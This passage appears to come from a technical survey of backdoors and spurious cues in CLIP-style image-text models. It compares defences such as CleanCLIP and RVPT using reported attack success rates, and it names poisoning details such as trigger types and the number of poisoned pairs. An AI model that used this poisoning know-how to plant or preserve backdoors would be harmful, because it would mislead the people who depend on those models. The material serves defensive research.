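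A backdoor can survive when a new linear classifier is trained on the frozen encoder, because the encoder still moves pictures with the trigger to the same region of the embedding space. The backdoor then works if the new classifier assigns that region to the target class. Carlini and Terzis found unexplained cases where it doesn't, but only with backdoors. When they instead poisoned the model to misclassify one chosen photograph, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was.

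The linear example suggests a possible reason, because a probe also learns nothing about directions that never vary in its training data. Suppose the text embedding of "banana" has a component of 0.6 along a fruit direction, which separates photographs of bananas from other photographs, and 0.8 along a text direction, in which ordinary photographs don't vary. A patch that moves a picture's embedding along either direction raises its similarity to the text. But training on photographs teaches the probe to put weight on the fruit direction and doesn't train it to put any on the text direction. If the patch mainly uses the text direction, the backdoor works in zero-shot classification and fails with the probe.

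A patch that shifts image embeddings along the fruit direction can fool both classifiers, even if it moves them far beyond those of any real banana, because a linear classifier's score keeps rising in that direction. This may explain why Bansal and colleagues' probe was vulnerable even though, in one of their poisoned models, triggered images were far from photographs of bananas. One could test this by measuring how much of the trigger's shift lies in directions along which clean embeddings vary.

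A simpler explanation is also possible, because the backdoors of Carlini and Terzis were weaker in zero-shot classification to begin with. A classifier with slightly different boundaries between classes could turn many of their narrow successes into failures.

### When the new data contain the cue

With natural cues, the absence of the trigger is no longer an issue. A company that fine-tunes a model on bird photographs will have plenty of lakes in its data, most of them behind waterbirds. The training signal for a cue and a word from the earlier linear analysis can also be written as

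$$S_{ac}=P(a)\,(p-\hat p)$$

Here P(a) is the share of pictures in the new data that contain the cue, p is the share of those pictures whose captions contain the word, and p̂ is the average probability the model gives to such captions when the cue is present. A planted trigger doesn't appear in clean data, so P(a) is zero and fine-tuning provides no signal to strengthen or weaken the association. For a natural cue, fine-tuning strengthens the association if p̂ is lower than p, weakens it if p̂ is higher, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal.

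Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tested CLIP on Waterbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so about 95% of each kind match their background.

Before fine-tuning, the CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder recognised 93.4% of landbirds on land but only 44.9% on water, and 91.6% of waterbirds on water but only 59.0% on land. At these rates, given the group sizes in the training set, the model would answer "waterbird" for about 86% of pictures with water, where the true share of waterbirds is 85%, and for about 7% of pictures with land, where it is 1.6%. Answers are only a rough substitute for the probabilities in the formula, but they suggest that fine-tuning puts almost no pressure on the model to weaken the water cue, and some pressure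 to tie land more closely to "landbird".

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model in several ways, each time training only the final linear layers that map into the joint embedding space and freezing the rest of both encoders. For contrastive fine-tuning, they turned the labels into captions with CLIP's 80 templates. The table compares this with fine-tuning on an ordinary classification loss. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, and the worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

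| | ResNet-50, average (%) | ResNet-50, worst group (%) | ViT-L/14, average (%) | ViT-L/14, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90.8 | 44.9 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 81.3 | 77.1 | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| Classification loss | 93.5 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 58.1 |

The ResNet-50 result with the classification loss is roughly what the formula predicts. The model improved on typical pictures, but its performance on the worst group remained little better than chance. The result with the contrastive loss seems to contradict the formula, because the worst group improved by 32 points even though the data still favoured the background cue.

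The improvement came from relying less on the background. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 93% when bird and background matched and 48% when they didn't. Afterwards, it was at most about 81.5% when they matched and at least 77.1% when they didn't. But average accuracy fell by more than nine points, although a better fit to the training data should have raised it. This is probably because Yang and colleagues stopped each run where accuracy on the worst group of a validation set was highest. The figures therefore show the model at its best point for unusual backgrounds, not where further training would have taken it. Someone without background labels couldn't choose that point, and might get a model that relies more on the background.

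Much of the larger vision transformer's gain may come from predicting "landbird" less often. Before fine-tuning, it predicted that label too often on both backgrounds. It recognised only 34.0% of waterbirds on land and 55.6% on water, compared with 99.3% of landbirds on land and 90.2% on water. Fine-tuning on labelled examples can correct this without changing how the model uses the background.

Yang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most affected the model's score for each class. Their measure compares how well the correct class's map overlaps the bird with how well any wrong class's map does at best, and 0.5 means the two are equal. In the worst group for ResNet-50, this measure fell from 0.479 to 0.128 after contrastive fine-tuning, even as accuracy rose. They take low values as a sign that a model is right for the wrong reasons.

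This may be too harsh, because the low value could reflect an imbalance between the two maps instead of greater reliance on the background. With two classes, the wrong class's share of the overlap is 1 minus the right one's. If fine-tuning made the "waterbird" map cover the bird in every picture, waterbirds would get high values and landbirds low ones, and the average would stay close to 0.5. The average was 0.507 before fine-tuning and 0.510 after. For the transformer, the measure rose from 0.551 to 0.697 in the worst group.

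Fine-tuning produced a clearer improvement in a case from ImageNet. The ResNet-50 model correctly classified only 30.8% of baby pacifiers in pictures without a baby, and often labelled them as water bottles. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on those two classes, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.7% with the contrastive loss and 96.2% with the classification loss. These figures are rough because the test set has only 50 pictures per class. Choosing between two classes is also much easier than choosing among 1,000.

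The training data for both tasks contained counterexamples: 240 birds on the wrong background in Waterbirds, and pacifiers without babies in ImageNet. A model that relies on the cue matches these pictures poorly with their text, so they produce large updates against the association. Clean data contain no such counterexamples for a planted patch.

Fine-tuning could also teach a cue that pretraining did not. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP classified hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, no worse for blond men than for other groups. Classifiers trained on CelebA often do badly on blond men because the set contains few of them. By the formula, fine-tuning CLIP on those portraits would reward it for using gender as a cue for hair colour. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their fine-tuning experiments, so this prediction remains untested on that set.

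## What weakens an association, and at what cost

Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the contrastive loss alone hardly weakens a backdoor unless the updates are large enough to damage the model. More effective methods change the loss, the training data or the part of the model that is trained. Most of them lower accuracy somewhat, though the drop may appear only on images outside the main test.

### How CleanCLIP works

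CleanCLIP trains both encoders on clean pairs, like ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, but adds a self-supervised loss. For every batch of 64 pairs, Bansal and colleagues make an altered copy of each image and each caption. They alter the images with AutoAugment, which applies distortions such as rotations and colour changes, and the captions with automatic edits such as swapping words or replacing them with synonyms.

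If x̃ and ỹ are the embeddings of the altered images and captions, the self-supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_j\cdot \tilde{x}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot \tilde{x}_k/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{y_j\cdot \tilde{y}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{y_j\cdot \tilde{y}_k/\tau}}\right)$$

In the left-hand sum, each image has to pick out its own altered copy from the altered copies of all the images in the batch. The right-hand sum sets the same task for captions. Neither sum compares an image with a text. CleanCLIP therefore keeps the contrastive loss and minimises a weighted total,

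$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$$

where both weights are normally 1. The table shows what happened to the four poisoned CC3M models after ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs. The patch is the trigger that the literature calls BadNet.

| Trigger | Attack success before (%) | Self-supervised loss alone | Both losses | Clean accuracy before (%) | Self-supervised loss alone | Both losses |
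|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94 | 0.9 | 10.46 | 19.06 | 13.05 | 18.10 |
| Blended pattern | 99.45 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 18.33 | 11.09 | 18.14 |
| Slight warping | 99.17 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 18.83 | 12.79 | 18.69 |
| Label-consistent patch | 83.58 | 0.9 | 11.08 | 19.33 | 13.43 | 18.99 |

Training with the self-supervised loss alone almost eliminated the patch backdoor, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Such a drop is likely because the loss depends only on the products x·x̃ between image embeddings. If training rotated all the image embeddings together and left the text embeddings in place, the loss would not change, but the images would no longer match their captions.

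This drift can't fully explain why the backdoor disappeared, because the model kept two thirds of its accuracy on ordinary pictures while the attack success rate fell below 1%. The self-supervised loss must have disrupted the model's response to the trigger much more than its response to ordinary content.

Adding the contrastive loss restored most of the accuracy but left more of the backdoor intact. An attack success rate of 10.46% is more than 100 times what we would expect if mistakes were spread evenly across 1,000 classes. A larger weight on the self-supervised loss, λ₂, lowers the rate. For the blended trigger, each increase in λ₂ from 0.5 to 8 lowered it and hardly changed the accuracy. For the patch, the rate was 7.7% with a weight of 8.

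### Less clean data, and captions from elsewhere

The next table shows attack success rates after CleanCLIP with different clean data. The first three result columns use subsets of CC3M, and the last two use 100,000 pairs each from MS-COCO and SBU Captions, another set of captioned photographs.

| Trigger | CC3M, 10,000 pairs | CC3M, 50,000 | CC3M, 100,000 | MS-COCO | SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
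| Patch | 53.00 | 50.32 | 10.46 | 29.31 | 2.5 |
| Blended pattern | 5.9 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 0 | 19.74 |
| Slight warping | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 3.79 | 5.4 |
| Label-consistent patch | 27.52 | 20.28 | 11.08 | 5.96 | 0.04 |

(For the blended pattern with 100,000 pairs, Bansal and colleagues report 7.2% here and 9.8% in their main results.)

If margins are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, training on 10,000 pairs lowers the average margin from 3.24 standard deviations to 0.08, and training on 100,000 lowers it to −1.26. The smallest set therefore accounts for about 70% of the fall, although the measure makes its effect on the patch look much smaller. If the number of epochs stays at ten, fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, so the table can't separate the effect of more varied data from that of more training.

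The association with the warping trigger disappeared even with 10,000 pairs. This fits the earlier suggestion that some distortions resemble the trigger, since AutoAugment also bends and rotates pictures. But the association with the blended pattern disappeared almost as easily, and that pattern looks nothing like a rotation. Bansal and colleagues conclude more generally that associations with visible patches are harder to remove than those with triggers spread over the whole picture.

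With MS-COCO and SBU Captions, accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the new captions and the pretraining data. The learning rate is another possible reason. They raised it to 0.0005 for these runs, which is 50 times the usual setting for CleanCLIP and equal to the peak rate in pretraining. The results also vary a great deal by trigger. MS-COCO worked better against the blended pattern and SBU Captions against the patch, but this may be mostly chance because there was only one model per trigger.

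CleanCLIP also weakened a backdoor that Bansal and colleagues had added to OpenAI's published model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Training on 250,000 clean image-text pairs cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

### When pretraining already used a self-supervised loss

The models in these tests all learned their backdoor from the contrastive loss alone. Some training methods add a self-supervised loss from the start because it tends to improve zero-shot accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained poisoned models with and without this added loss, then applied CleanCLIP, counting a model as clean if the attack success rate was 5% or less.

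On a set of six million pairs, the purely contrastive model could reach this threshold without losing accuracy, which was 23.76% before and 24.04% after. The model pretrained with both losses started at 23.86%, but its best version below the threshold had only 13.05%. On CC3M, accuracy rose from 16.00% to 16.49% for the contrastive model and fell from 17.04% to 14.16% for the model pretrained with both losses.

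The next table gives the change in accuracy needed to reach the threshold, relative to the starting accuracy. The image encoder is a ResNet-50 in every row except the one for vision transformers.

| Model and trigger | Pretrained or poisoned with the contrastive loss alone | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, patch | +3% | −17% |
| Six million pairs, patch | +1% | −45% |
| Six million pairs, label-consistent patch | +10% | −16% |
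| Six million pairs, patch, vision transformer | −30% | −41% |
| Published CLIP poisoned by fine-tuning, patch | −17% | −33% |

Models with a self-supervised loss did worse in every row. However, the last two rows show that CleanCLIP can substantially reduce accuracy even for purely contrastive models. The published CLIP model started at about 60%, so a relative loss of 17% left it at about 50%. It had been trained on 400 million pairs, and 100,000 clean pairs can't represent everything it learned from them. A model trained from scratch on a few million pairs has learned less that CleanCLIP could erase.

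Bansal and colleagues lost far less accuracy with the same kind of model, but they only reduced the attack success rate to 17%. Most of the accuracy loss may come from removing the last part of a backdoor. The two experiments also used different numbers of poisoned pairs and different amounts of clean data, so comparing them can't confirm this.

Lack of tuning doesn't explain the failures. Verma and colleagues tried 23 learning rates on the six-million-pair model trained with both losses, and only 12 on the one trained with the contrastive loss alone. Doubling the clean data, fine-tuning for up to 100 epochs and giving the self-supervised loss more weight all improved the trade-off slightly, but none removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. Shrinking all the model's weights and adding random noise before fine-tuning didn't work either.

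The results are also best cases, because they come from the epoch and learning rate with the highest accuracy among those that kept the attack success rate below 5%. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, so can't choose this way. This matters less for the purely contrastive model, since three runs with different learning rates all ended with a low attack success rate and good accuracy. With both losses, training to the end was unsafe because the backdoor could return.

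Contaminated cleaning data also did more harm to models pretrained with both losses. When five of the 100,000 cleaning pairs were poisoned, the six-million-pair model lost about 80% of its accuracy before it reached the threshold. The CC3M model's attack success rate never fell below 90%.

Two differences in pretraining weaken the comparison. The purely contrastive models were trained with batches of 256 and the others with batches of 128, so the others received twice as many updates per epoch. Verma and colleagues also used the most accurate checkpoint of each purely contrastive model, but for the other models they chose the checkpoint closest to it in accuracy. This makes the starting accuracies comparable, but the two kinds of model were probably at different stages of training. Training a purely contrastive model with batches of 128 would help to separate the effect of the loss from that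 of the batch size.

### What this implies about the mechanism

Bansal and colleagues say that CleanCLIP works because it trains each modality independently. The backdoor depends on a link between a cue in images and a word in captions, and a loss that never compares images with captions should break that link. The results with different values of λ₂ support this, as do the very low attack success rates with the self-supervised loss alone.

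But if training each modality separately were enough, CleanCLIP should also work on models pretrained with the same self-supervised loss, since the clean pairs and the procedure are the same. Bansal and colleagues also found that this loss didn't prevent most backdoors from forming. When they used both the contrastive and self-supervised losses throughout pretraining on poisoned data, attacks succeeded 90.72% of the time with the patch, 99.16% with the blended pattern and 88.42% with warping. This is weaker evidence against their explanation, because the poisoned pairs kept restoring the link during training.

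The label-consistent patch was an exception in that experiment, with a rate of 0.01%. But Verma and colleagues measured a rate of 88.01% for a label-consistent patch with the same combination of losses on six million pairs, so the self-supervised loss doesn't reliably prevent this kind of backdoor either.

Alternatively, removing the association may require a loss that is new to the model. A model that has never trained to match distorted copies of images starts with a high self-supervised loss, and reducing it requires large changes to the features, including those that respond to the trigger. If pretraining has already reduced this loss, further training on it changes the features little. This would also explain why repeating the contrastive loss on its own is ineffective.

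Verma and colleagues tested this idea with the added classification loss described earlier, which was new to their models. They tried both SigLIP's categories and categories made by grouping the poisoned model's own image features into 1,000 clusters. Neither version removed the backdoor. They conclude that the real reason is "stronger poison induction", meaning that pretraining with both losses plants the backdoor more firmly.

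The test shows that not every new loss is enough. Newness may still matter, because the two familiar losses stayed in place and may have kept the features from changing. The categories may also have been easy to predict from the model's existing features, in which case the new loss required little change.

Their own explanation also has a problem, because the backdoors that were harder to remove don't look stronger by the usual measure, attack success rate. On six million pairs, the patch's success rate before cleaning was 99.98% with the contrastive loss alone and 99.45% with both losses. In the published CLIP model, the rates were 99.20% and 90.24%, which correspond to average margins of about 2.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. The association with the smaller margin was harder to remove. If "stronger" only means harder to remove, the explanation just restates the result.

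One possible explanation is that the two kinds of backdoor differ in stability. The self-supervised loss in pretraining also applies to the poisoned pictures, and it trains the model to give a patched picture and its distorted copy similar embeddings. The response to the patch may therefore become stable under the kind of distortion that CleanCLIP uses later. Comparing triggered pictures with their distorted copies in both kinds of model would test this. So would fine-tuning with a different family of distortions, which would also show whether a self-supervised loss can still weaken the backdoor when part of the loss is new.

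Verma and colleagues recommend pretraining with the contrastive loss alone, which lowers accuracy somewhat but keeps later cleaning possible. This is reasonable for someone who expects to need CleanCLIP, but less compelling if another method can remove the backdoor. The finding may also apply to SigLIP 2, though that model's additional losses differ from the one tested in these experiments.

### Filtering the data or changing pretraining

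Someone who still has the training data can try to stop the association from forming by filtering out the pairs that teach it, but a few missed pairs can be enough to create it. Bansal and colleagues combined their version of anti-backdoor learning with an unlearning loss meant to undo the effect of the flagged pairs. The attack success rate was still 99.89% for the patch, 99.41% for the blended pattern, 99.74% for warping and 88.20% for the label-consistent patch.

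The failure is unsurprising because the detector had missed about 530 of the patched pairs, and far fewer had been enough to plant a backdoor. A better detector might succeed. The outlier scores described earlier can find 95% of the patched pairs in CC3M, which would leave about 12 of 230. Bansal and colleagues tested no number below 75, so their results don't show whether 12 would be enough to plant a backdoor.

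For label-consistent poisoned pairs, the same detection rate would miss about 80 of roughly 1,600 and discard 11% of the clean data. The amount of clean data that filtering discards therefore depends heavily on how much the poisoned pairs look like ordinary ones.

Another approach keeps the suspect pairs but changes how the model trains on them. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SafeCLIP. During pretraining, SafeCLIP repeatedly divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set according to the cosine similarity between image and caption. It applies only losses within one modality to the risky pairs, so the model can learn from the image and from the caption without learning to associate the two. RoCLIP, an earlier method from the same group, matches each image every few epochs with the most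 similar caption in a random pool, so that a poisoned image doesn't always train with its planted caption.

SafeCLIP depends on how well similarity identifies the poisoned pairs. A picture of a dog captioned "banana" should have a low similarity early in training, before the model has learned to associate the patch with "banana". Bansal and colleagues tracked poisoned pairs during training and saw their similarity rise quickly after that, so SafeCLIP has to divide the data before then. Label-consistent pairs are harder to identify because the picture and the caption match from the start. Both methods also require pretraining the model again, so they don't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

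### Pushing a model away from its old features

Singh and colleagues' *Perturb and Recover* works on models that are already trained. It removed most of a patch backdoor by pushing the embeddings away from their old positions. The contrastive loss then restores the similarities between clean images and their captions, but not the link between the trigger and its target, which no clean pair depends on. Moving the embeddings doesn't guarantee this result, because training could rotate the image and text embeddings together, which would leave every similarity unchanged and the backdoor intact. In practice, training evidently changes the features less uniformly.

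*Repulsive visual prompt tuning* (RVPT), from Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar push but keeps all the original weights frozen. A vision transformer has a vector for each small square of the picture, plus one that collects information for the final embedding. Prompt tuning adds extra vectors to these and trains only the added ones. RVPT adds 50 at each of the later layers, which amounts to 0.27% of the model's parameters.

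The training data are a few labelled pictures from the task for which the model is meant, 16 per class in the main experiments. An ordinary classification loss rewards correct answers. A second loss, the *feature-repelling loss*, measures how similar the collecting vector c is to its counterpart o in the original poisoned model, averaged over the layers with prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FR}=\frac{1}{L-D}\sum_{i}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos(c_i^{d},\,o_i^{d}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{RVPT}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FR}$$

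Here i indexes the pictures in a batch, d indexes the layers after layer D, L is the number of layers, and α is normally 2. To reduce both losses, the prompts have to change the features as much as possible while preserving only what helps classify the pictures. The trigger doesn't help classify clean pictures, so neither loss preserves the model's response to it.

Zhang and colleagues compared RVPT with CleanCLIP and a linear probe on the same poisoned models, each made by fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which contained a trigger. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. BadCLIP is an attack designed specifically for contrastive image-text models.

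| Treatment | Patch | Blended pattern | Slight warping | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.69 (63.04) | 98.52 (62.64) | 87.18 (62.42) | 99.83 (61.33) |
| CleanCLIP | 23.79 (57.91) | 0.25 (57.69) | 11.10 (59.07) | 89.70 (57.55) |
| Linear probe | 3.05 (59.64) | 5.52 (59.69) | 0.65 (59.66) | 99.70 (59.33) |
| RVPT | 0.05 (62.76) | 0.02 (62.36) | 0.03 (62.48) | 2.76 (61.81) |

RVPT did best against every trigger, and it was the only method that worked against BadCLIP. One picture per class brought the success rates of the patch and the blended pattern close to zero, while lowering BadCLIP's below 5% took eight pictures per class. RVPT also worked when the training pictures included none from the target class, "banana". The patch's success rate was then 0.01%, so the prompts can't have worked simply by learning what real bananas look like.

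The comparison favours RVPT in one way, because RVPT trained on labelled ImageNet images and was tested on ImageNet, while CleanCLIP trained on web captions and never saw the test classes as labels. But the linear probe also had labels, and it failed against BadCLIP.

A defence can lower the attack success rate and still leave the model misclassifying pictures that contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models assigned such pictures their true class. A clean model was right on 58.29% of pictures with the patch, and the poisoned model on 10.36%. Accuracy was 39.66% after CleanCLIP, 28.02% with the linear probe and 58.94% with RVPT. The linear probe rarely answered "banana", but the patch still disturbed most of its answers, as one would expect with the image encoder unchanged.

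Zhang and colleagues attribute CLIP's vulnerability to backdoors to its encoding of many features that the task doesn't need. They measured the cosine similarity between a picture's features and those of a slightly altered copy, and found it much lower in CLIP's deeper layers than in a transformer trained only on ImageNet. RVPT raised this similarity, which shows that it makes the features more stable. But sensitivity to small changes can't be the whole cause of a backdoor, because classifiers trained only on labels can learn backdoors too.

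### Where the cost appears

RVPT seems to reduce accuracy very little on ImageNet, but it reduces accuracy more on other pictures of the same classes. Its training used only ordinary ImageNet photographs. The next table gives accuracy on five test sets for the models poisoned with the patch.

| Test pictures | No treatment (%) | CleanCLIP (%) | RVPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.04 | 57.91 | 62.76 |
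| ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs | 55.39 | 50.95 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 41.73 | 34.62 | 35.17 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 67.11 | 61.81 | 58.39 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that ImageNet classifiers misread | 31.47 | 25.71 | 16.52 |

RVPT nearly halved accuracy on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended, keeping the features that predict ImageNet classes and discarding others. But the discarded features help make a contrastive model useful on unfamiliar pictures. CleanCLIP lost more accuracy than RVPT on ordinary photographs and less on the most unusual ones, so the better choice depends on what the model is for.

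The loss also appears in larger systems that use the encoder. Zhang and colleagues connected a poisoned CLIP encoder to LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, and had it write captions. For pictures containing the trigger, the target concept appeared in 95.12% of captions with the untreated encoder, 23.03% after CleanCLIP and none after RVPT. Caption quality, measured by word overlap with human captions, was 6.22 with the untreated encoder, 4.32 with CleanCLIP and 4.51 with RVPT. RVPT therefore lowered the score by more than a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that RVPT preserves performance on clean inputs.

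CLIPGuard, the 2026 repainting method described earlier, leaves the model unchanged. But it reduces accuracy and has to process every picture, while fine-tuning happens once.

BadCLIP shows that a defence that works against simple patches may not work against other triggers. In February 2026, researchers reported that associations designed to last can survive many defences.

None of these experiments with CleanCLIP and RVPT tested accidental cues, and there are reasons to doubt that either method would weaken them. AutoAugment may rotate or recolour a picture of a cow on grass, but the cow and the grass stay together, so CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss does not train the model to separate them. RVPT preserves whatever predicts the labels in its training pictures, and grass predicts cows. Its poor result on ImageNet-A could mean that it makes the model rely more on typical surroundings, though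 those pictures are unusual in many other ways. Training on counterexamples, such as cows on beaches, addresses these cues more directly. Counterexamples helped when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on birds with mismatched backgrounds.
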